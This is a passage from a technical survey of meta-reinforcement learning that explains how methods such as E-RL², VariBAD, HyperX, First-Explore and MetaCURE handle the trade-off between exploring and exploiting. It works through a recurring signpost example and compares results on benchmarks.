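where χ(j) is 0 in an exploring episode and 1 in any other. An exploratory action therefore gets credit only for what it contributes to later episodes.

The researchers tested E-RL² in Krazy World, a grid game in which colours and controls change from task to task. A square of a given colour might give a reward, block the way or kill the agent. With three exploring episodes, E-RL² reached the best final score of the four methods compared. RL² did poorly because, as its recorded runs showed, the agent typically found one rewarding square and then stopped exploring. In a second test, on 20 × 20 mazes, E-RL² solved many of the mazes, while RL² solved them only sporadically.

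Stadie and colleagues applied the same idea to model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in which the agent adapts by changing its weights. MAML trains starting weights from which a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning produce a good policy for a new task. The early episodes supply the data for those steps, but MAML's usual training signal does not account for how early behaviour affects that data. Their version, E-MAML, adds a term that makes early actions more likely if the reward after the weight change is high, whatever reward those actions brought at the time. E-MAML learned faster than MAML in Krazy World, but Stadie and colleagues left open whether the added term works by encouraging exploration, as they had intended.

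With E-RL², the designer must choose how many episodes to set aside and accept any losses in them. E-RL² also makes rewards rarer during training. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests this may be worthwhile when frequent immediate rewards would otherwise keep the agent from exploring for a larger reward later.

### Training the belief separately

In RL², one network has to learn both to infer the task and to act on that inference from a single reward signal. Humplik and colleagues split the work between two networks. During training, the designer usually knows which task the program has drawn, so a belief network can learn to predict a label for the task from the agent's history. The policy network receives the belief network's internal representation along with the current state. The agent doesn't need the labels after training.

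The belief network learns probabilities even though each label names a single task. Its penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Before the signpost agent has any evidence, predicting one half for each task gives an average penalty of 0.69, while predicting 0.9 for one of them gives 1.20. The average penalty is always lowest when the network predicts the true belief. Humplik and colleagues can also train this network on old data, because the belief doesn't depend on why the agent acted as it did.

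The label can be a full description of the task, an index number, or the action that an expert trained on that task would take. In every case, the method assumes that someone can tell the training tasks apart. The policy also still has to discover exploration on its own. If the signpost agent always takes C, its belief network keeps correctly predicting one half and is never trained to interpret the sign.

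### VariBAD

VariBAD also gives the policy an explicit belief, but it needs no labels. Zintgraf and colleagues train a recurrent encoder to turn the history into a bell curve over a short list of numbers, m, that represents the task. A second network, the decoder, has to predict rewards and state changes from m. An encoding of the task is useful to the decoder only if it captures how the task behaves. The whole system maximises

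expected total reward + λ × sum over steps t of [fit(t) − KL(belief at t ‖ belief at t − 1)]

Here fit(t) is the average log probability that the decoder gives to the states and rewards of the entire trial, using values of m drawn from the belief at step t. The KL term discourages changes in the belief that don't improve the predictions, and λ sets the weight of prediction relative to reward. In practice, the encoder learns only from prediction and the policy only from reward, which avoids conflict between the two goals.

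The decoder has to predict the future of the trial as well as its past. In a grid with a hidden goal, only decoders trained on both gave an accurate belief. Decoders trained only on the past predicted no reward in any unsearched cell, since the agent had never yet found one there, while those trained only on the future wrongly predicted rewards in cells the agent had already searched.

The policy receives the mean and variance of m, so it can learn to search when the variance is large. PEARL's policy receives only a single random draw, which doesn't show how uncertain the agent is.

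In the hidden-goal grid, from the third episode on, VariBAD matched an agent that knew the goal's position. The Bayes-optimal agent did so one episode earlier. VariBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal strategy in four of 20 training runs and RL² in none, although both came very close on average. The two methods differed more when the trial ran past the four episodes they had trained on. RL² got worse, while VariBAD's belief stayed fixed on the goal it had found.

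Zintgraf and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of tests in which a simulated robot arm must reach a hidden position, push an object to it, or pick up an object and place it there. The table gives success rates in per cent. The figures for the older methods come from earlier work by Yu and colleagues.

| Method | Episode measured | Reach | Push | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 10th | 48 | 74 | 12 |
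| PEARL | 10th | 38 | 71 | 28 |
| RL² | 10th | 45 | 87 | 24 |
| VariBAD | 1st | 100 | 100 | 29 |

VariBAD's 29% success rate is an average over 20 training runs. Six runs learned to pick and place, which implies a success rate of about 97% in those six, and the other 14 learned nothing. Zintgraf and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful agents never explored enough during training to find out what adaptation could achieve.

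### Bonuses that disappear

HyperX adds two temporary bonuses to VariBAD to fix this problem. During training, the agent maximises

task reward + λₕ × novelty of the state and belief + λₑ × error in predicting the latest reward and state

and the weights λₕ and λₑ shrink towards zero. The novelty bonus encourages the agent to try different ways of exploring, but it is meaningful only if the belief is. Early in training, the encoder hasn't yet learned to distinguish the tasks, so the agent needs the second bonus to send it where the decoder's predictions are poor and the encoder has most to learn.

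Zintgraf and colleagues tested HyperX on the task with treasure hidden in tall grass, where the agent can either search the grass or climb a mountain to see where the treasure is. Early in training, the agent searched the grass. Then it found the mountain top and stayed there to collect the prediction-error bonus, and staying there lowered its task reward. As that bonus faded, it learned to look from the top and go straight to the treasure. All ten training runs ended with this strategy. VariBAD, RL² and the method of Humplik and colleagues learned only to search the grass, as did HyperX with the novelty bonus alone. With the prediction-error bonus alone, HyperX found the better strategy in about 70% of runs.

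HyperX also needed both bonuses to perform best with the simulated animal that must run forwards or backwards and gets informative rewards only far from the start. This time the agent had to learn its own belief. Six earlier methods averaged returns of about zero, while HyperX averaged 820. It averaged 462 without the prediction-error bonus and about zero without the novelty bonus. When the belief network was trained on labels, the agent needed only the novelty bonus and averaged 840. The prediction-error bonus therefore seems to have much the same effect as labels, making the belief useful early enough to guide exploration.

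The bonuses help only when training would otherwise miss the right strategy. Zintgraf and colleagues found that VariBAD succeeded without the bonuses on two sparse-reward tests from earlier work.

### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind, an AI company, applied the same basic approach on a far larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes the Adaptive Agent (AdA), which sees a simulated three-dimensional world through a camera. Each task has a goal and rules about what happens when certain objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube in their place. Some or all of these rules may be hidden from the agent, which then has to discover them by experiment.

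AdA trained on trials of one to six episodes, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. (The paper swaps these terms, calling a single attempt a "trial".) AdA's memory is a Transformer, a network that can directly access stored records of earlier steps. Recurrent networks without this ability hardly adapted in these worlds.

Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything, so the team used an automatic curriculum. It estimates how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance on a task, then repeats the tasks with the largest estimated gaps. The estimate is based on the last episode of the trial, after the agent has had time to adapt. Agents trained with the curriculum did much better than agents trained on tasks drawn uniformly at random.

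A curriculum also changes how often the agent meets each task, and the agent learns these frequencies as its prior. If a curriculum presented task 1 of the signpost example in four trials out of five, the agent would learn to pull A immediately, even if it later met both tasks equally often.

AdA's other main aid was distillation, in which one network learns to match another's action probabilities. For the first four billion training steps, the teacher was a smaller agent that had already been trained. A Transformer with 265 million parameters did clearly better than one with 23 million when both were trained with distillation, but much worse than the smaller one without it. The teacher chooses its actions from the same history as the student, so it avoids the usual problem with informed experts.

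AdA improved with extra episodes on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks. Bauer and colleagues also compared it with people on 30 hand-designed tasks. Both improved over repeated episodes, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the players' scores, though the players complained of lag, which may have lowered their scores. In one task, where combining the wrong objects leads to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations in the first episodes. Once it had found the right one, it went straight to those objects and combined them faster each time.

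These experiments show that AdA learns to experiment, but they are weaker evidence on whether it balances experimenting against the reward it loses by doing so. The main results give the score in the last episode, which leaves out reward lost in earlier ones. When it had only one episode, AdA did as well as an agent trained only on single episodes, so learning to adapt did not harm its first attempt. AdA stopped improving after about 13 episodes, but training on up to 24 episodes extended the improvement, especially with a longer memory.

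### Learning from recorded data

All these methods let the agent collect its own experience during training. An agent that has to learn from recordings may be unable to tell which facts distinguish the tasks. Dorfman and colleagues found this ambiguity in logs of agents that each visited only their own goal. It also arises in the signpost example if the logs come from agents that knew their task. In every log from task 1, A earns +1, and in every log from task 2, B earns +1. A single task in which both actions always earn +1 would produce the same logs.

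An agent trained on these logs has no reason to explore, because every recorded action succeeded. Its first pull earns −4 on average, and it can't learn from the logs what a reward of −9 means. A belief network would also wrongly learn to treat choosing A as evidence of task 1. That rule holds in the logs, where agents chose A only when they knew they were in task 1, but not for an agent that chooses A without knowing its task.

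Dorfman and colleagues copy recorded behaviour from one task to another and recalculate its rewards, which would add the missing losses of 9. But none of the original agents read the sign, so the new agent could still learn only to pull A or B and see what happens. Logs of random behaviour would include some readings of the sign and remove the false link between action and task.

### Objectives missing from training

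Even an agent that collects its own data learns to pursue only the kinds of objective its designers include in training. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limit. Zero-shot reinforcement learning trains an agent without task rewards to pursue many possible objectives. It describes each state by a list of features, φ(s), and each objective by a list of weights, z, so that the reward is approximately φ(s) · z. To pursue a new objective, the agent estimates z from observed rewards and follows the policy already learned for that z.

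This normally requires a large set of states labelled with rewards, and it breaks down when the dynamics also vary between tasks. The new method, MetaBFM, adds a memory that infers the dynamics and lets the agent estimate z from rewards it collects itself. Its policy maximises a mixture of two value estimates:

(1 − α) × value for the inferred objective z + α × value learned from rewards during training

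The rewards used in the second estimate combine task rewards, with weight β, and a bonus for exploring, with weight 1 − β. When α and β are both 1, the method is ordinary meta-RL and learns the balance from reward. When α is 1 and β is 0, the agent only explores. When α is 0, it pursues its current estimate of the objective. A designer who changes these settings during a trial is choosing the balance by hand.

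Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated walker on 10,000 variations of its body and the ground, using only a reward for walking forwards. In its meta-RL setting, MetaBFM walked about as well as a standard meta-RL agent. When the reward was changed to favour crouching or walking backwards, the standard agent failed to adapt. Each training trial lasted only two episodes, but with α at 0, MetaBFM kept improving at the new objectives for many more.

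The method still depends on having learned the necessary behaviour during training. On a larger version of Meta-World, MetaBFM matched standard meta-RL on the 45 training tasks but failed on five new manipulation tasks, whether it followed the rewards directly or inferred the objective. In all 50 environments, it learned to move the arm to hidden targets, a new objective that used familiar movements.

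## Why does training on total reward often teach an agent not to explore?

Training on total reward reinforces an exploratory action according to the reward that follows it. Early in training, little reward follows because the agent hasn't yet learned to use what it finds out. In the signpost example, an agent can therefore learn not to read the sign, even in trials long enough that reading it could increase total reward. Liu and colleagues described this failure in problems where exploring loses no reward but the agent gets no useful signal about the value of exploring. Norman and Clune, in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, described a worse form, in which exploring also loses reward and training steers the agent away from it.

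### The coupling problem

Exploration and exploitation are each hard to learn until the agent is good at the other. Liu and colleagues give the example of a robot chef, which has a reason to look for ingredients only if it can cook with them, but can't learn to cook until it finds them. If the robot finds everything and then burns the meal, the low reward counts against the search as well as the cooking. The robot then searches less, so it gets less practice at cooking.

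A small bandit problem isolates the difficulty. Each trial has an unscored exploring step followed by a scored exploiting step, and the agent chooses from the same actions on both. Suppose there are eight actions and eight equally likely tasks. On the exploiting step, a different action earns 1 in each task and the rest earn 0. On the exploring step, action 8 reveals the task and the other seven reveal nothing. An agent that explores with action 8 and then takes the rewarded action always earns 1, while an agent that doesn't know its task averages 1/8 whichever action it takes.

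Their version of RL² keeps a table of estimated values instead of a neural network, and updates it by this rule:

value of exploring action a ← highest estimated value of any exploiting action, given what a revealed

After action 8, the agent can be in eight different situations, one for each task, and it has to learn the right response to each separately. After an uninformative action, its situation is the same in every task, so it soon learns that it can earn about 1/8 there. For a while, action 8 therefore looks worse than the uninformative actions. An ε-greedy agent then takes it only when exploring at random, about once in 80 trials if ε is 0.1. Learning speeds up once the estimated value of action 8 exceeds the others, but that takes many trials.

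Liu and colleagues prove how large the delay can be in a longer version of the problem. Only one sequence of H exploring actions reveals the task, and only one sequence of H exploiting actions, different in each task, earns the reward. With A actions to choose from, there are M = A^H tasks. They compare RL² with their own method, DREAM, which rewards exploration for revealing the task and so doesn't have to wait for exploitation to improve. Both learners act at random throughout. The expected number of samples each needs to settle on the right exploring sequence is

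- DREAM: at most of the order of A^H × log(A^H)
- RL²: at least of the order of A^(2H) × M × log(A^H)

RL² can learn the right response in one task only from a trial that draws that task and includes the revealing sequence followed by the rewarded sequence. The chance of this is 1 in M × A^H × A^H. DREAM only has to learn that one exploring sequence gives a different result in each task and the others don't. The table shows both formulas for eight actions, without their constant factors.

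| Length of sequence, H | Tasks | DREAM | RL² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 17 | 1,065 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 266 | 1.1 million | 4,096 |
| 3 | 512 | 3,194 | 837 million | 262,144 |

These figures overstate the gap that a designer should expect. Unlike RL², DREAM receives a label for each training task. The proof also counts samples until the agent can never again prefer a wrong exploring sequence, which for RL² means learning the right response in every task. In the eight-action bandit, RL² could begin to favour action 8 once it knew the response in a few of the tasks. Unlike a table, a neural network may also apply what it learns in one task to another. In simulations of the bandit with one exploring step, the gap still grew with the number of actions, and making the agents less random helped DREAM and slowed RL².

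The coupling problem in this bandit delays learning but doesn't prevent it. RL² can represent the best policy and will find it with enough samples.

### When exploring loses reward

Norman and Clune add two conditions. The best policy has to give up immediate reward in order to explore, and exploring has to pay only if the agent then exploits reliably. The signpost example meets both, and a ten-step trial shows how the failure develops:

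1. An untrained agent picks each of the four actions with equal probability, whatever it remembers. It averages −2.4 per step.
2. If it happens to read the sign on the first step, it loses 2. If it happens to take C, it earns 0.4. The other nine steps average −21.6 in total either way, because the agent doesn't yet use what it read. Reading the sign therefore lowers the total by 2.4 compared with C.
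3. Training makes C more common and the other actions rarer.
4. Suppose the agent now takes C on 97% of steps and each of the other actions on 1%. At the start, it read the sign and then immediately pulled A or B about once per trial. Now it does so about once in 550 trials, so it has almost no chance to learn what the sign is for.

Reading the sign increases total reward only after the agent has become very good at using it. Suppose that on each step after reading, the agent pulls the right one of A and B with probability q and the wrong one otherwise. Each of these steps earns 10q − 9 on average. In a ten-step trial, reading the sign beats always taking C only if q is above 0.967. Longer trials lower this threshold only slightly, and never below 0.94. An agent that follows the sign correctly nine times out of ten averages 0 per step after reading, so it would still do better with C.

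Training on total reward discourages exploration most strongly when a half-trained agent's mistakes lose a lot of reward. If the agent took C whenever it failed to act on the sign, reading the sign would increase its total reward in a ten-step trial once it acted on the sign 45% of the time.

An agent trained on total reward can still learn to explore. It reads the sign often in early trials, and it might learn to use the sign before it learns to avoid it. Which it learns first can depend on the training algorithm and the network's random starting weights.

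Norman and Clune describe this failure as previously unrecognised, which is only partly right. Liu and colleagues had already explained how a low reward after a good exploring episode leads an agent to stop producing such episodes. Norman and Clune add the effect of the reward lost by exploring. In the eight-action bandit, an agent that takes action 8 and then responds at random averages 1/8, the same as the best uninformed agent. Exploring there is never worse than not exploring, and only a poor estimate can make it seem so. In the signpost example, reading the sign loses reward for the untrained agent, so even a perfect estimate of what that agent earns favours C, and collecting more data from it would not change this.

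The coupling problem remains even when agents lose no reward by exploring, as with E-RL². In Liu and colleagues' grid of buses, E-RL² agents still learned to walk to the goal without finding out where the buses go, and earned no more than an agent that never explored.

### First-Explore

Norman and Clune's remedy, First-Explore, trains two policies and combines them only after training. One learns to earn as much as it can in a single episode, given a record of earlier exploring episodes. The other learns to explore in ways that improve the next exploiting episode, and its own reward doesn't count. In the experiments, the two policies share a Transformer and differ only in its final layer. They take turns in each training task:

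1. The exploring policy plays an episode, which goes into the record.
2. The exploiting policy plays an episode using the record. This episode does not go into the record.
3. If the exploiting episode matches or beats the best one so far in this task, the exploiting policy learns to imitate it.
4. If the exploiting episode beats the best one so far, the exploring policy learns to imitate the exploring episode that came just before it.

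After training, the designer chooses when the agent switches from the exploring policy to the exploiting one. In a trial of n episodes, the agent explores for the first k and exploits for the remaining n − k. The designer tests different values of k on new tasks and keeps the one with the highest average total reward. This needs no retraining, whereas E-RL² fixes the number of exploring episodes before training. The chosen k differed between training runs of First-Explore, depending on how good each run's two policies were.

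Choosing k this way accounts for the reward lost while exploring, which training had left out. If each step of the signpost example is an episode, the test would select one step of exploring in a ten-step trial and none in a four-step one. The comparison is fair because the agent has already learned to use the sign.

But S, A and B all reveal the task, so nothing leads the exploring policy to choose the sign over the other two. If it settled on A, the ten-step trial would earn 5 on average instead of 7. Choosing k controls how long the agent explores but not how much reward it loses per exploratory step.

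First-Explore also doesn't fully solve the coupling problem, because the exploring policy still learns from the results of exploitation. If the exploiting policy can't use any of the information it receives, the exploring policy gets no useful signal. But it is no longer penalised for exploring, so it can keep supplying varied experience until exploitation improves.

### Three tests

Norman and Clune compared First-Explore with earlier methods on three problems in which exploring loses reward. They also built versions of two of these problems in which exploring doesn't lose reward. The table gives average total reward per trial, over five training runs for each learned method.

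| Method | Bandit, exploring loses reward | Bandit, costless | Treasure rooms, exploring loses reward | Treasure rooms, costless | Ray Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 | 2.0 | 11.1 | 0.47 |
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 | 0.2 | 7.2 | 0 |
| VariBAD | not reported | not reported | 0.2 | 9.6 | 0 |
| HyperX | not reported | not reported | −0.2 | 7.5 | 0.07 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

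The bandit has ten arms and 100 pulls. One arm always gives 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each pull of those arms adds some noise. An agent told which arm was best would earn about 149. Four of the five RL² runs learned to pull the safe arm every time, for a total of exactly 50, and the average across all five implies that the fifth earned about 80. First-Explore earned close to nothing for about ten pulls, then its reward per pull jumped to nearly the best possible.

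When the safe arm gives 0, the same as the average of the others, exploring sacrifices no reward on average. RL² earned 117.9 in this version. Raising the safe arm's reward from 0 to 0.5 can only increase the reward available, yet it cut RL²'s total by more than half. This is the clearest evidence for the trap, because the method and almost everything about the problem stayed the same.

In Dark Treasure Rooms, the agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid and sees only its own coordinates. Eight hidden objects have values anywhere between −4 and 2. The agent collects an object by stepping on it, and the object returns in the next episode. A trial has ten episodes of nine steps. An object picked at random loses 1 on average, but one in three is good, with an average value of 1. If the agent returns n times to each good object it finds, discovering an object is worth

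−1 + n/3

so exploring pays only after more than three returns. RL² and VariBAD learned to stay almost still. HyperX moved more, but mostly over cells it had already visited, and it didn't make good use of what it found. First-Explore's 2.0 is slightly above 1.78, which is the most an agent could earn by exploring perfectly for one episode and then only exploiting. It did this by exploring for two.

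Every method did much better in the version without penalties, where all the objects have values between 0 and 2. The failure doesn't depend on an extreme penalty, because it also occurred when Norman and Clune tried milder ones. With values down to about −2.8, an agent can break even by returning just once to each good object, but the best of the three earlier methods still earned only 0.8, against 4.4 for First-Explore.

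Ray Maze is the most complex of the three. The agent finds its way through a randomly generated maze using 15 distance readings. It can see three goal locations but not whether they are good. Each gives +1 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise, and the agent can collect only one per episode. A trial has four episodes. Trying a new location with n episodes left afterwards has an expected value of −0.4 + 0.3n, which is 0.5 in the first episode, 0.2 in the second and −0.1 in the third. The best plan is to try one location, return to it if it is good, and try another in the second episode if it isn't. The expected total reward is at most 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.64.

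RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot and earned exactly 0 in every run. First-Explore earned 0.47, close to the 0.5 that is the most an agent can earn by always exploring once and then exploiting. Earning the other 0.14 requires exploring again only after a bad result, which a fixed number of exploring episodes, k, doesn't allow.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

First-Explore also beat the earlier meta-RL methods on the problems where exploring requires no sacrifice of reward, so the trap doesn't explain all of its lead. It uses a Transformer and a training rule based on imitation, while the earlier methods ran on the published code for VariBAD (which also ran RL²) and HyperX. Changes in one method's score between the two versions of a problem are therefore better evidence than differences between methods. The bandit gives a cleaner comparison than the treasure rooms, where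 the no-sacrifice version also contains more reward. Ray Maze has no such version, so the earlier methods may have failed there partly because the maze is hard.

Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of the bandit results because, despite some tuning, neither performed well even in the version where exploring doesn't require giving up reward. They suspect that these methods suit small sets of distinct tasks better than a bandit whose average rewards vary continuously. The bandit results therefore include only one meta-RL baseline, RL², though they tuned it separately for each version.

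They also claim that the earlier methods fail however long they train. In the treasure rooms, RL² and VariBAD stopped moving almost at once, and HyperX ended with the same behaviour whether it trained for ten times as long or a tenth as long. On the bandit, RL² was still improving after ten hours, so they extended its runs to 40 hours, twice as long as First-Explore's. But in the treasure rooms and the maze, the earlier methods trained for only ten hours, while First-Explore trained for 50 to 75. These results make slow training an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out that some run would eventually learn to explore. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

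Adaptation at a much larger scale may have the same weakness. Norman and Clune note that the Adaptive Agent always tried to maximise its reward in the current episode. They suggest, but did not test, that it might struggle when it had to give up some of that reward.

### Exploring with later exploration in mind

First-Explore rewards each exploring episode only for improving the next exploiting episode. Norman and Clune illustrate why this can be short-sighted with an explorer who has four days to explore a plain and must start from the centre each morning. Walking in a spiral covers as much new ground as possible on the first day, but on the second day the explorer has to cross that ground again to reach anything new. Exploring one quarter of the plain covers just as much on the first day and leaves three untouched quarters for the other days. A rule that counts only one day's progress would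 score the two plans equally. Norman and Clune suggest rewarding an exploring episode for its effect on all later exploiting episodes, with less weight on distant ones.

Another weakness of the imitation rule is that it depends only on whether an exploiting episode matched or beat the best so far, not on how much a failed episode lost. An exploiting policy trained this way could come to favour a gamble that often sets a record but occasionally causes a large loss. Norman and Clune expect the two-policy approach to work with other training algorithms, which could take the size of losses into account.

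They also propose replacing the fixed k with a learned rule for when to stop exploring. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, train an agent with such a rule for a related problem, in which it has to identify the right answer from a set of possibilities. One network learns the agent's belief about the answer, and another chooses the next observation or stops. The reward is

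- −1 for each further observation
- λ × the belief in the most likely answer, on stopping

The agent should therefore continue only while it expects each further observation to raise that belief by more than 1/λ. The algorithm adjusts λ during training so that the agent meets a chosen limit on errors. It can also calculate the reward that stopping would have earned at every point in a recorded trial, including points where the agent continued, so it has many more examples of this decision to learn from than the agent's own stops provide.

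The number of observations can then vary from task to task, which would help in Ray Maze. But the penalty is the same for every observation, and the agent gets no reward for acting on the answer. In the signpost example, it would again have no reason to prefer the sign to A or B, and it might identify the task in a trial too short for the answer to be useful.

### Other ways out of the trap

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, report results that seem to contradict this. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to choose arms in a three-armed bandit, using reward alone. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and an agent told the best arm scores 1, their agent scored 0.70 and Thompson sampling scored 0.61. The agent's score fell to about 0.04 when the task changed after every pull, and to about zero when its memory was very short.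 They conclude that exploration bonuses may be less necessary than designers think.

Rentschler and Roberts' set-up leaves out two parts of the trap. The bandit has no safe arm that gives more reward than the average of the others, so an untrained agent doesn't give up reward by exploring. The training data came entirely from random actions, so the agent kept receiving evidence about exploratory actions however little it valued exploring. Before each test, they also filled the agent's memory with records of random actions, which may have reduced its need to explore.

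One possible remedy is to choose the agent's training actions at random, so that it can't avoid exploring. This works only if random actions are reasonably likely to produce both useful exploration and a good response to it, as they often do in the signpost example. In the longest problem that Liu and colleagues analysed, RL² still needed an enormous number of samples, even though both learners used random actions.

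Grigsby and colleagues protect exploration differently, by training MetaBFM across the whole range of its exploration settings, so that it keeps the ability to explore even if it exploits poorly. In a small grid with sparse rewards, the agent found more reward when its exploration setting started high and was lowered later than when it pursued its current estimate of the objective from the start. On Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, the agent kept reaching new parts of the table when told to explore, but mostly repeated its first attempt when told to follow reward. An agent whose first attempt succeeds has no reason to try anything else, so this repetition isn't necessarily a fault.

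Some recent work attributes the difficulty to learning too many things at once. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the large amount of training that robots with complicated bodies need to the same mutual dependence. Its method first learns about the tasks with a simplified agent, then keeps that knowledge fixed and uses it to set subgoals for the real robot. This prevents the robot's clumsy early movements from spoiling what the system has learned about telling tasks apart.

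Other researchers have kept the older idea of ignoring reward during exploration. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) applies it to language models that search for information over several attempts. In its experiments, this helped on ASearcher, a set of questions that require several rounds of searching.

Good exploration may not be enough, however. In *Task-Specific Exploration in Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Task Reconstruction*, Stoican and colleagues (2026) found that agents had more trouble adapting than researchers had assumed, even with full information about the task. Their agents did adapt when training included an additional learned reward for adapting. A designer who sees an agent ignore the sign should also check what the agent does when given the answer directly.

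## Should an agent be rewarded for learning which task it is in?

Rewarding an agent for learning which task it is in gives it a reason to explore before it can use what it finds. An untrained signpost agent loses reward by reading the sign, because it doesn't yet act on the answer. If the designer also rewards it for getting the answer, it can learn to read the sign before it learns to use the answer, which avoids the coupling problem. But this can also reward the agent for learning things about its task that will never help it.

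### Measuring what the agent has learned

The usual measure is information gain. For a single step,

information gain = log₂(belief in the true task after the step) − log₂(belief in the true task before it)

The training program draws the task, so it can calculate this reward even though the agent doesn't know which task it is in. Reading the sign raises the agent's belief in the true task from one half to 1, which is a gain of 1 bit using base-2 logarithms, and taking C gains nothing. The gains from successive steps add up to the total change in the logarithm of that belief. Averaged over tasks, this total is the mutual information between the task and the agent's experience, which is how much the experience reduces uncertainty about the task on average.

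A designer can give the whole reward at the end of the exploring episode or spread it over the steps. *Agent Probing Interaction Policies* (2019) describes an agent that had to identify the type of opponent in its environment. The agent learned to move to where it could watch the opponent react, but it sometimes wandered on the way because its only reward came at the end of a fixed-length episode. The paper proposes a reward at every step for how accurately a classifier identifies the opponent's type. This reward encourages the agent to identify the opponent early, because it then collects the higher reward on every later step. A reward for information gain counts each discovery only once, so a designer who wants the agent to hurry has to add a discount or a small penalty per step.

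### Rewarding better predictions

Computing a belief is often infeasible, so several methods reward the agent for experience that improves a prediction. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, trained one policy to probe a new environment for a few steps and another to do the task afterwards. A network compresses the record of the probing into a short list of numbers. The probing policy's reward is

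error of a predictor without the record − error of a predictor with the record

where both predictors forecast the next state from the current state and action. The forecasts concern data that an ordinary task policy collected, so the probing policy earns most for information about situations that arise during the task. To make that information necessary, Zhou and colleagues also put different environments into the same state and took the same action in each. Only a predictor that knew something about the environment could then forecast the different results.

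They tested the method on a robot arm that strikes an object towards a target, varying the object's mass and damping, and on a hopping robot, varying eight physical properties of the robot and the ground. In both tests, the agent did better than several common alternatives and about as well as one that was given the physical properties directly. But the predictors forecast only states, so an agent can't learn from this reward to look for a hidden goal if the tasks differ only in where the reward is.

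Wang, Zhou and He (2020), in *Learning Context-aware Task Reasoning for Efficient Meta-reinforcement Learning*, also trained a separate exploring policy and rewarded it for informative steps. They made its behaviour partly random because they had found that an agent could infer its task better from a mixture of stored experience than from a single run.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, derived their reward directly from information gain. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief in the true task changes in proportion to

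probability of the result in the true task / probability of the result given the agent's experience so far

The logarithm of this ratio is the information gain, so the training program can estimate the gain without computing a belief. MetaCURE trains one predictor that receives the task as input and another that receives only the agent's experience. The exploring policy's reward is the second predictor's error minus the first's, plus the ordinary task reward times a weight.

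Subtracting the first predictor's error solves the "noisy TV" problem, in which a curious agent keeps watching something random. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot that had to find a goal on a semicircle, in an area where one part produced random readings. Late in training, the predictor that knew the task still had an average error of 1.312 in that part, so a reward for prediction error alone would have kept attracting the robot there. The difference between the two errors, however, averaged −0.006. Early in training, the reward worked much like ordinary curiosity, because the predictor that knew the task became accurate after about 0.5 million samples, while the other needed about 1.5 million.

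MetaCURE outperformed eight other methods on six movement problems, most of which gave the agent little reward until it was close to succeeding. In one, a simulated walker had to find an unknown target speed. MetaCURE tried the range of possible speeds in the first episode and walked at the target speed in the second, while PEARL, which uses posterior sampling, covered only a narrow range of speeds in an episode. Removing the information reward greatly reduced MetaCURE's performance.

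In the practical version of this reward, Zhang and colleagues avoid estimating probabilities by measuring error as squared distance. Squared error measures how large a surprise is, which needn't match how much the agent learns from it. In the signpost example, before the agent knows its task, the best forecast for A is its average reward of −4. The true reward is +1 or −9, so the squared error is 25 either way. If the program represents the sign's message as 0 or 1, the best forecast is 0.5 and the squared error is 0.25. The predictor that knows the task makes no error in either case. A and S both provide exactly 1 bit, but without rescaling, the agent would earn 100 times as much information reward for pulling A.

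### Rewarding the agent for finding a group of tasks

An agent may be able to identify a group of similar tasks much sooner than the exact task. Chu and Wang (2023), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Exploratory Task Clustering*, built a method called MiLET on this idea. It learns to sort the training tasks into clusters without receiving any labels for them. In a new task, the exploring policy earns a reward for reducing uncertainty about the cluster:

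uncertainty about the cluster before the step − uncertainty about the cluster after it

The weight on this reward falls during the exploring episode. Another term first encourages the agent to consider different clusters and later to keep to one. The exploring policy also earns the ordinary task reward throughout.

MiLET has no label for the true cluster, so it rewards the agent for becoming more confident, whether or not it is correct. On a single step, this can conflict with rewarding correctness. Suppose an agent has a belief of 0.8 in task 1 but is in task 2, and new evidence brings it to even odds. Its belief in the true task has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, an information gain of 1.3 bits. Its uncertainty has also risen, from 0.72 bits to 1 bit, so a reward of this form would penalise the step. The two rewards agree on average if the agent's beliefs are accurate, but those beliefs may be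 inaccurate early in training.

Chu and Wang tested MiLET on a four-legged robot that had to reach an unknown goal. In one version the goals lay in four separate areas, and in the other they were spread evenly around a circle. The table gives average returns over three training runs, and returns closer to zero are better.

| Method | Goals in four areas | Goals around a circle |
|---|---|---|
| VariBAD | −168.6 | −162.4 |
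| MiLET, 2 clusters | −132.3 | −128.6 |
| MiLET, 4 clusters | −125.4 | −113.7 |
| MiLET, 6 clusters | −123.6 | −99.7 |
| MiLET, 10 clusters | −128.6 | −142.7 |

Grouping tasks helped MiLET even when the goals lay around a circle and formed no natural groups, because it divided the circle into arcs and shared what it learned between neighbouring goals. With ten clusters, it confused tasks near the boundaries and lost much of the advantage. On four movement problems, MiLET had nearly settled on a cluster after about 20 steps, and it did better in the second episode than the other methods, including MetaCURE. When rewards were sparse, every method failed with the four-legged robot until Chu and Wang enlarged the rewarded areas to include its starting position.

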